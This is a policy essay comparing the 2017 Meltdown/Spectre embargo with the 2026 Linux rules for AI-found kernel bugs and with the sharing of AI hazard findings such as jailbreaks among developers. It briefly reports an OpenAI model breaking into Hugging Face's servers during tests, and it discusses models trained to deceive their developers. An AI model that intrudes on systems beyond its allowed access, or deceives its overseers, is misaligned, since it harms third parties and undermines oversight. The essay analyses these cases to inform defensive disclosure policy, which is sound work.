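Hastings and Simha Sethumadhavan argue in *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) that vendors have a financial reason to want long embargoes, because they can go on selling flawed products to buyers who don't know about the flaws. They write that software makers typically fix a flaw within 90 days, but Intel knew about Microarchitectural Data Sampling for over a year before the public did. They also argue that publicity makes vendors act. Meltdown affected Intel's PC and server chips but not AMD's, and once customers knew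 that, Intel had a strong reason to sell corrected chips, which it announced in late 2018.

Readers made related objections in LWN's *Comments on "Improving the handling of embargoed hardware-security bugs"* (2018). One asked whether a chip maker is liable if it keeps selling parts it knows are defective. Another worried that a chip maker could use the embargo to patent every possible fix, which would hurt small competitors that hear about the flaw later. Neither cited an actual case. A third doubted that software makers stop selling their products during an embargo either.

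The best reply in that discussion came from a reader, brooksmoses, who argued that an embargo adds little risk if it is short compared with the time the flaw has already existed. Such flaws had been in processors for two decades, and the 216 days before Meltdown became public added about 3 per cent to that. If attackers hadn't found the flaw in two decades, they were unlikely to find it during the embargo, and publishing without a fix would have revealed it to everyone. This argument depends on the chance of discovery staying roughly constant, which it did not in 2017, when several teams were close to finding the flaw. Long embargoes are therefore most dangerous for flaws in busy fields of research, and most of the flaws in the table were in such fields.

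Hastings proposes that the industry set up its own regulator to mediate between researchers and vendors, modelled on JEDEC, the trade body that sets standards for memory chips. When researchers discovered Rowhammer, an attack that changes bits in memory, the makers of memory chips and of the circuits that control them could have blamed each other. JEDEC got them to share the work of defending against it. Its members include big buyers of memory, such as cloud and aerospace companies, and Hastings thinks they pushed JEDEC to take the problem seriously.

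Companies follow JEDEC's standards because a memory chip that doesn't fit other makers' products is nearly impossible to sell. But a processor maker that ignored a ruling on disclosure would lose nothing comparable unless its largest customers insisted that it comply. A regulator made up of processor makers would also share their interest in delaying disclosure, so buyers and researchers would need real votes.

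An authority with its own engineers could still usefully check whether a vendor needs the extra time it asks for, which neither CERT/CC nor the finder can easily do. Project Zero had few ways to check this in 2017. The finder's deadline remains the main outside limit on delay, but finders sometimes extend it. Google described the 131 days it gave AMD as a "one-off exception" to its usual policy, seven years after it had let the chip makers have 216.

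## Software flaws found by AI and the Linux rules of 2026

The companies in the 2017 embargo assumed that few outsiders would find the same flaws before the fixes were ready. At least three groups did, but their members had studied processors or security for years. AI tools now let many more people search the same code in much the same way, and these people often find the same flaw at about the same time. In 2026 the Linux developers stopped keeping fixes secret when the person who found the flaw had used AI.

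### Several finders at once

In April, Willison (2026) reposted figures from Willy Tarreau, a member of the kernel's security team. About two years earlier, the team had received two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week, but the extra reports were worthless AI output. Since the start of 2026, the team had received five to ten a day, and most were correct. It also saw duplicates daily, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

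Greg Kroah-Hartman is more sceptical about quality. *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (Samuel, 2026) summarises an August talk in which Kroah-Hartman estimated that a quarter to a third of even the best models' findings are false, which is compatible with Tarreau's "most". Neither man gave a duplication rate, so their accounts can't be compared directly with the 2017 studies, whose higher estimate was that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws were found again by someone else within a year.

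*AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how Lee Jia Jie, an intern at the Singapore security firm STAR Labs who had never worked on the Linux kernel, used AI to find a bug that could give an ordinary user full control of a machine. The bug had been in the kernel for two to three years. Lee prepared an attack for a hacking contest with a top prize of $70,000, but the category closed before his turn. An AI system called KyleBot had reported the same bug two days before the contest.

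Kroah-Hartman thinks chatbot services pass on one user's discovery to others who ask similar questions. He may be right, but similar models given the same source code and similar instructions will tend to produce similar results anyway.

In a simple model of an embargo, new finders turn up at random, at a constant average rate of one every *m* days. The chance that nobody else has found the flaw after *t* days is then e^(−t/m).

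| Average wait for another finder | After 7 days | After 90 days | After 216 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 years (20 per cent found again within a year) | 99.6% | 95% | 88% |
| One year | 98% | 78% | 55% |
| One month | 79% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| One day | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

*Toy calculation: chance that nobody else has found a flaw*

The one-month row shows that keeping a flaw secret for a week can be worthwhile even when keeping it secret for seven months is hopeless. The next person to find the flaw may not be hostile, so these figures overstate the danger to users. But defenders can't tell whether that person will report the flaw or exploit it.

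### What the Linux guide requires

Linus Torvalds merged the revised reporting guide on 29 November 2026, according to Goodtech's *Linux 7.4 : le noyau durcit ses règles de sécurité*. The revised guide extended a rule from May 2026. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) explains that Tarreau prepared the revision because six months of small edits had left the guide inconsistent.

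The September version of the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* guide already contained the central rule that anyone who used AI assistance to identify a bug "must treat it as public". The reporter must not publish a reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the bug).

In September the report was supposed to go to a public list. Under the November version, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, the finder publicly posts a fix and a description that leaves out how to exploit the bug. The finder then sends the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers, with a pointer to the public patch.

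| | Found with AI | Found without AI, and serious enough for private handling |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Posted publicly at once | Written privately, then released |
| Delay once a fix is ready | None | Up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases |
| Full report and reproducer | Private | Private unless the reporter agrees to publish |

*How Linux developers handle security bugs in the kernel*

The seven days begin when the release process starts, once developers have a robust fix, not when the flaw is reported. The only valid reason for a delay is to allow testing and large-scale installation. The guide therefore sets no limit on how long developers may take to write the fix, work that took up most of the 216 days in 2017.

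Reporters also have a seven-day limit. Rudra notes that developers will probably drop a report if the reporter doesn't answer their questions within that time. Newcomers must send one report and wait until someone confirms that it is in good shape before sending more.

### Why the maintainers gave up secrecy

Torvalds proposed the rule on 6 May 2026 in a mailing-list discussion where Peisach also raised objections (2026, *Documentation*). He argued that a bug found with "more or less standard AI tools" is not secret, and admitted that a disastrous inbox might have influenced him. Two days later Kroah-Hartman agreed, saying that the number of duplicate reports was no longer funny.

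Tarreau went further in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), writing that embargoes "now play against security" because users stay exposed while developers wait. He thought the AI model's strength mattered little, since a determined attacker could run a small model repeatedly until it found the flaw. In his view, larger models mainly save time, which helps defenders more than attackers.

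According to the Linux kernel guide, secrecy also produces worse fixes, because a small closed group may overlook legitimate uses of the code and can't test widely. The microcode of January 2018 is an example. Several parts of the kernel project now run automated tests on publicly posted patches before accepting them, and fixes that finders submit privately miss those tests.

The maintainers also have a practical motive. Antipov (2026) reports in *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности* that in early November OpenAI presented an experiment in which AI found 948 kernel flaws that let a local user gain extra privileges. At five to ten reports a day, those flaws alone would fill the private list for three to six months.

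Other projects seem to be moving the same way. Coopersmith's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) lists the makers of three widely used domain name lookup programs among the maintainers who appeared to agree.

### Objections to the rule

Joshua Peisach replied to Torvalds that people don't necessarily know about a bug just because anyone could find it. Somebody still has to look, and publishing draws attention to a flaw that perhaps only a few people had noticed. He pointed to Dirty Frag, a set of kernel flaws that its finders published in May with its own website, after somebody had broken the embargo and before there was a patch.

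Peisach is right about the distinction, but daily duplicates suggest that many people are looking for flaws. Dirty Frag is also a weaker example against the November procedure, under which the fix appears together with the description. Peisach's suggestion that the rule be temporary, because a codebase contains a limited number of bugs, deserves more attention than it got. Kroah-Hartman expected about 18 busy months while developers worked through old bugs. But developers keep adding code, and the number of recorded flaws in the Tom's Hardware headline *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* is far more than a private list could handle.

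A harder problem is that the fix itself reveals the flaw, as it did in December 2017. Leaving exploit details out of the commit message helps only against readers who can't work them out from the code, and the AI tools that find bugs can also study patches. Under the guide, attackers get a clue on the same day the fix becomes available, but most people run a distributor's kernel and have to wait for the distributor to adopt the fix.

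In October, Ubuntu and Red Hat's main Linux product still lacked fixes for a kernel networking flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026). Anthropic said it had exploited the flaw to run commands with full control of certain servers. The guide strongly advises people who report bugs not to contact the distributors' private list until maintainers have accepted a fix, and for an AI-found bug, the fix is public by then. This makes the wait for distributors' fixes harder to shorten.

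The case for the rule therefore depends on whether attackers would find the bug anyway during those days or weeks. They probably would if several people reported it on the same day. If finding it took one researcher months of guided work with an AI tool, following the rule sacrifices some protection for little gain. Developers accept that loss partly because they can't easily tell the two kinds of bug apart. They also rely on reporters to admit using AI.

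### The reports sent to the wrong list

On 20 and 21 October 2026, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, sent six confidential reports to public mailing lists. Kroah-Hartman replied to ask why they were there and told the senders to review their internal procedures, according to WinFuture's *Linux* (2026).

Five of the flaws were in the Linux kernel and one was in a separate network program. Two kernel flaws, both in code that shares files over a network, had a severity rating of 9.0. For one of those, developers had a fix in a branch meant for Linux 7.5, although version 7.3 had just come out. A flaw in a graphics driver had no patch, but only the title of that report became public.

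A flaw with a lower rating, 7.8, was the most urgent because its public report included a working exploit. It let an ordinary user change the in-memory contents of files they had permission only to read. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* that the support company TuxCare used the exploit to gain full control on several versions of AlmaLinux, CloudLinux, Debian and Ubuntu. By 23 October AlmaLinux had patched kernels in testing but had not released them for general use. On 24 October the security company Sysdig knew of no attacks and advised administrators to switch off the file-sharing component where they didn't need it.

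Nothing indicates that AI found these flaws. Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026) reports that kernel developers had received a report of the 7.8 flaw from another source the week before. Its secrecy was therefore already weak, and most of the harm from the accident came from publishing the exploit before the fix. Under the November guide, the fix for an AI-found bug comes before the exploit.

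In 2017 outsiders inferred the secret from public patches, but in this case an insider published it. Such slips become more likely as the number of confidential reports grows. In the message Tarreau was answering, Jeremy Stanley, another open-source maintainer, gave the risk of premature disclosure as one reason to stop embargoing flaws found by AI.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix important software first. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for general release. The named partners were Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software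 also got access.

Anthropic itself also searches widely used open-source software for flaws. People check the serious findings before the company reports them privately to the maintainers, who normally get 90 days before publication. One of the first flaws it announced had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. The chip makers did not tell OpenBSD about Meltdown and Spectre in 2017, but this time the project received a report and fixed the flaw.

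Glasswing's partners, like the 2017 group, include Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and a company with a commercial interest again decided who else could join. But the Linux Foundation, which employs Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman, was a named partner from the start, whereas in 2017 Intel told the kernel's maintainers late and in pieces. Glasswing also includes a bank and security companies. Apart from antivirus makers, nobody whose main job is defending systems got early notice of Meltdown.

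In 2017 the partners were told about a few specific flaws, while Glasswing gives its partners a tool that can find new ones, including in software that belongs to organisations outside the group. A small hosting company without access is at the same disadvantage as in 2018, but with many flaws instead of three.

The Linux rule covers more than the argument for it supports. Torvalds said that bugs found with standard tools are not secret, and he explicitly excluded nation-state efforts and special hardware. Glasswing's restricted model is not a standard tool either, so some of its findings may be unknown to anyone else, but the written rule still treats them as public. This removes the head start that Anthropic is trying to create, unless Tarreau is right that small models find the same bugs with more attempts, in which case it makes little difference.

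### Whether processor flaws could follow the same rule

The *Security bugs* guide doesn't cover processor flaws, for which Linux has a separate procedure with no maximum embargo length. The AI rule would be hard to apply to them because it assumes that the finder can post a fix. The guide tells reporters to have their AI tool write one. Only Intel could write the microcode for variant 2 of Spectre on its processors, and it took until March 2018 to replace the faulty version.

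Kees Cook pointed out that publishing Meltdown in the summer of 2017 would have left users without a fix for months. Developing the fix openly and with AI help might have shortened that wait, but Windows and the BSDs would still have needed their own fixes.

A 216-day embargo may not last either. In the toy calculation, with one new finder a month, the chance that nobody else finds a flaw in that time is less than one in a thousand. Processor flaws may be found more slowly than Linux flaws, because Linux's source code is public, while chip makers keep their designs secret and a tool has to experiment on real chips, as Fogh did. But such experiments are easy to automate, and an AI tool could have run hundreds of variations on Fogh's failed one.

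A chip maker that receives a report of a flaw could test how easily others might find it with AI. The company could give widely available AI tools the published research and an affected chip, but not the report, and see how often they find the flaw. If they find it quickly, the company should assume that others will too, bring in the operating system developers immediately and publish as soon as a software mitigation works, even if the microcode is unfinished. If repeated attempts fail, a longer embargo is easier to justify. The company would have to repeat the test every few months because the tools keep improving.

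## Sharing AI hazard findings between developers

AI developers also find hazards that affect other companies' products, such as a trick that gets past the safeguards of competitors' models as well as their own, or a dangerous capability in a new model that rival models will soon have. Since March 2025 the largest American developers have had a formal agreement for sharing such findings.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

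The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit that AI companies launched in July 2023 and still fund. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all the members signed after about a year of work with their lawyers and technical experts.

The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards, and tampering with its training data. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models, and the people behind those attempts. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

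Forum members may use the information they receive only for certain purposes. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, including testing models, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents and repairing the company's own weaknesses. Most are explicitly limited to safety and security. A company that hears about a rival's dangerous capability may therefore build a test for it, but presumably may not use the information to make its own model more capable. The 2017 embargo had less need of such a rule because AMD could hardly have used the details of Meltdown to build a better chip, whereas an AI developer might learn a lot from a competitor's findings.

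The Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum then used this material to write guidance on hacking and biology requests that could serve good or harmful ends. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It plans to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers (those with the most capable models), and to explore sharing with governments.

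### What outsiders cannot check

The full agreement is not public. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on a discussion site, welcomes the Forum but reports finding no information on how it would enforce the agreement, "if at all". The Forum has not published how many findings its members have shared, how soon after discovery they shared them, or whether anyone held something back. The claim that the sharing led to improvements comes from an organisation the members fund.

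Outsiders could reconstruct the 2017 embargo because kernel developers archive their emails and Congress questioned the companies. If one AI company privately reports a jailbreak to another, which then blocks it on its own servers, there may be no public record.

Public accounts of how AI developers cooperate against distillation are hard to reconcile. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies many of its abilities but not reliably its safeguards. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a consultant's blog post, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were sharing detection methods through the Forum to stop Chinese companies from doing this. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified to Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" to even discussing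 how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes his remarks. Both accounts could be true if the companies exchanged signs of copying and went no further, but outsiders cannot tell.

### Governments and new industry bodies

Many developers also talk to the American government individually through voluntary channels, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, according to *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit new models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The order also directs several departments to develop a classified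 way of measuring models' hacking abilities, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

US-CERT got no such notice in 2017, and 30 days is nearly as long as the 35 that computer makers had. But the order gives officials a model to examine without telling them what the developer already knows about it. If officials find a hazard with classified tests, they may also be unable to warn other developers.

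The White House has also launched a clearinghouse, but Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* describes its task as using AI to find and patch software flaws, which is separate from dealing with hazards in the AI models themselves.

Companies are setting up more bodies of their own. In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group around the chip maker Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The three hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's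 *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, so the companies would be adopting only part of its model.

### Proposals for a wider system

Two proposals would bring in people outside the largest companies. They deal with different findings.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a central coordinator to receive evidence of AI abilities that could serve attackers or defenders, through voluntary reports, compulsory ones or both. The coordinator would pass the noteworthy reports to defenders, who would analyse them and respond. The aim is to give the US government, developers and others as much time as possible to prepare. CERT/CC could have played a similar role with Meltdown, but nobody told it about the flaw during the embargo. Unlike a processor flaw, a dangerous ability has no obvious party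 to write the fix, so the coordinator would first have to work out who the defenders are. They might be software companies in one case and public health laboratories in another.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for outside researchers to report flaws in AI systems, with rules of conduct for those researchers. Developers would run disclosure programmes and promise not to sue people who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would send each report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw, because many jailbreaks work on several companies' models. Such a system should prevent mistakes like the one that left Google's own incident team uninformed in 2017. It would also give outside discoverers, such as the Graz team, a place to report their findings.

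*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, July 2026) argues for an "AI threat fusion center". Fusion centres in American government combine reports from several agencies, so an AI version could notice when two developers had separately found the same hazard. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster than starting new institutions. He is probably right about speed, but he runs one of those channels, and it reaches only six companies.

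The Forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from any legal duty to report incidents. It argues that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting requirements. That is plausible, but the separation means that an official body would learn of a finding only if the developer chose to report it or an incident forced the developer to.

### Three kinds of finding

An embargo makes sense when it gives people time to act. In 2017 the companies were preparing a fix, had a fairly good idea of who had to apply it and had set a publication date. But the fix itself revealed Meltdown before that date.

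The closest AI equivalent to Meltdown and Spectre is a safeguard failure that affects several developers' models. Each developer can train its model to resist the jailbreak or add a filter that blocks it, though similar jailbreaks may still work. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can protect every user at once, without waiting for computer makers or hosting companies to install anything. The filter is also private, so attackers may notice that the model has started refusing something, but they learn less from that than from source code. An embargo of a few weeks would probably be enough in most cases.

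A dangerous capability in one model is harder to fix. The developer can hold the model back, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos to Project Glasswing's partners, but this only delays the problem until another developer's model has the same capability. A lasting fix depends on the people an attacker would target. Software companies can patch the flaws the model finds, but small water companies, hospitals and local governments, which Meserole expects to be especially exposed, may not know they need to act.

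Just Security cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that open-weight models were 4–7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability in mid-2026, down from 6–10 months in 2025. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The 2017 embargo lasted just over seven months. If developers kept a new hacking ability secret for that long, the secrecy would end at about the time anyone could download a model that had it.

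Keeping quiet about a capability may not hide much. Meserole pointed out that in early 2025 researchers predicted the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 per cent at the start of 2026, and Mythos scored 93. Fogh similarly argued that published research had made Meltdown ripe for discovery. The useful secret is usually more specific, such as which piece of software the model can break into.

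An embargo is least suited to a training method that produces a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer found a cheap way to give an ordinary model expert knowledge of weapons. The only fix would be for other developers not to use the method, and a precise warning would teach it to them. The method would never become safe to publish. By the earlier toy formula, if each organisation has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking each month, six companies would have a 70 per cent chance of keeping the secret for one year but only a 16 per cent chance of keeping it for five. These figures exclude independent discovery.

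The Forum's categories don't mention training methods, though its 2025 announcement refers to "capability advances". Methods would be harder to handle if somebody would want to use them. Most developers would want to avoid a method that makes models deceive their developers, so a public warning about it might do more good than keeping it secret.

| | Meltdown and Spectre, 2017 | Safeguard failure in several models | Dangerous capability in one model | Training method that produces one |
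|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a fix end the need for secrecy? | Largely for Meltdown, less so for Spectre | Partly, as variants may still work | Only where defenders can remove the weakness it exploits | No |
| Is there a known list of parties able to apply it? | Mostly, but the companies left many out | Yes for models run on developers' servers, no for downloaded copies | No, it could include almost any organisation | No, it includes anyone who can train a capable model |
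| Is there an end date? | Yes, after extensions | Yes, probably within weeks | Only a rough one, when other models catch up | No |
| Does the fix avoid revealing the finding? | No, the Linux patches gave Meltdown away | Mostly | Partly, as holding a model back attracts attention | No, a precise warning describes the method |

*What an embargo needs, for the 2017 flaws and three kinds of AI finding*

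### Who would be left out

Start-ups and smaller developers are the most obvious counterparts of the BSD projects. None is a member of the Forum, and neither is SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, according to Just Security. A small company that runs its own model could have the same safeguard failure as OpenAI and learn of it on the day of publication, and it would have fewer people to fix it. The Forum's planned pilot may help, but it begins with other frontier companies, which need help least.

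Open-weight developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and Just Security notes that users can cheaply train such a model to stop refusing requests. A jailbreak therefore adds little to what a determined user of an open-weight model can already do, and early notice of one would matter mainly for the developer's next model. When the finding is a dangerous capability, these developers may determine how long everyone else has to prepare, because that time runs out when one of them publishes a model with the same ability. A closed group would therefore have reason both to tell them and to fear doing so. The chip makers faced a similar choice about whether to tell OpenBSD.

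Foreign laboratories would probably be the last to hear about a hazard. Intel told Lenovo about the processor flaws because Lenovo had to deliver the fix, but American AI developers don't depend on Chinese ones to protect customers, and they accuse Chinese companies of copying their models. Yet people around the world use Chinese models, and a safeguard failure that affects American models may well affect those too.

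Public evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, resemble CERT/CC. They test models from several companies, so they are well placed to notice a flaw that the companies share. The Forum's agreement does not include them, so an evaluator might find the same flaw on its own, as the Graz team did, without having promised to keep to the companies' disclosure date.

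A dangerous AI capability can also harm organizations outside the group that shares findings about it. During tests, an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for download. Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum, so it could not have expected a warning through the Forum about what such models could do.

### Competition law and rivalry

The companies seem to have had little trouble with competition law in 2017, when they shared defences and agreed on a publication date. They could probably have relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies from antitrust claims over exchanging information about cyber threats.

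An article in Just Security argues that this law doesn't cover hazards in AI models, and that fear of antitrust claims is now a main reason developers cooperate so little. Company lawyers cannot easily tell researchers what they may discuss with rivals. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and their formal opinions on particular plans often take months. The article's writers have an interest in the argument because their organisation advised the sponsors of a bill to change the law.

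The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, would protect two kinds of conduct from antitrust claims. Companies could share information or help one another in good faith to deal with listed risks, which include weapons, hacking, loss of human control and AI that improves itself in ways that lead to such dangers. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went.

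Information about a safeguard failure would fall under the first protection. An agreement to hold back a dangerous model or avoid a training method would need the second, because it would restrict what the companies make and sell. The Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notice secret, so the public might not know that competitors had agreed to a delay.

Under the bill, companies would have to prove that they acted only for the stated purpose, and those receiving information would need internal controls to prevent other uses of it. The government could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall. But the bill only permits sharing, so no developer would have to tell a rival anything or include the small companies that the Forum leaves out.

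Critics suspect the large developers' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the developers' request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. These objections are stronger against a joint slowdown than against sharing jailbreaks, because the companies already ahead gain most if everyone stops.

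Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Just Security counters that guidance cannot protect companies from private lawsuits or state law. A suit filed on 18 September supports that point. According to Hetzscholdt's *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (2026), it accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow development.

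Others, including Miller in the legal analysis *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, think existing antitrust law leaves developers enough room to cooperate on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports his remarks and says the Senate bill had been folded into an annual defence bill, but rates the odds of any such proposal passing in 2026 as slim.

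Rivalry may also limit cooperation, as Just Security concedes, and legal protection would not remove it. In 2017 the companies needed one another's fixes to protect their customers. An AI developer can protect its own users without help, and might even benefit if a competitor's safeguards fail in public. The Forum's members have nevertheless shared jailbreaks since 2025 without a new law. This suggests that antitrust fears discourage joint delays and action against distillation more than they discourage ordinary warnings.

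### Whether the comparison with 2017 holds

The best reason to reject the comparison with Meltdown is that an embargo has to end. The companies could publish Meltdown because, once people had installed the patches, attackers gained little from knowing how it worked. A recipe for a dangerous model would be as useful to an attacker in ten years as on the day somebody found it, so there would be no safe time to publish it. Safeguard failures, on this view, don't need the long schedule that caused so much trouble in 2017, because each developer can repair its own servers in days.

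The comparison rests on how the companies ran the embargo. The gaps in notification and the independent discoveries did not depend on a perfect patch, and both could happen among AI developers. Spectre had no complete fix either, and the companies published it with partial defences and have lived with the remaining risk since.

The value of an embargo depends largely on whether defenders can use the extra time. They can for safeguard failures, and a short embargo that includes smaller developers and public evaluators looks workable. For hacking abilities, the time is useful if software makers are told about the specific flaws and patch them before open-weight models gain the same abilities. For biological abilities, a few months may be too short to prepare much.

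A developer that found a dangerous training method would probably do better to tell a public evaluator than its competitors, since the evaluator has no commercial model to improve with it. The developer would still have to trust the evaluator's government, whose intelligence agencies might want to use the method to build a dangerous model.
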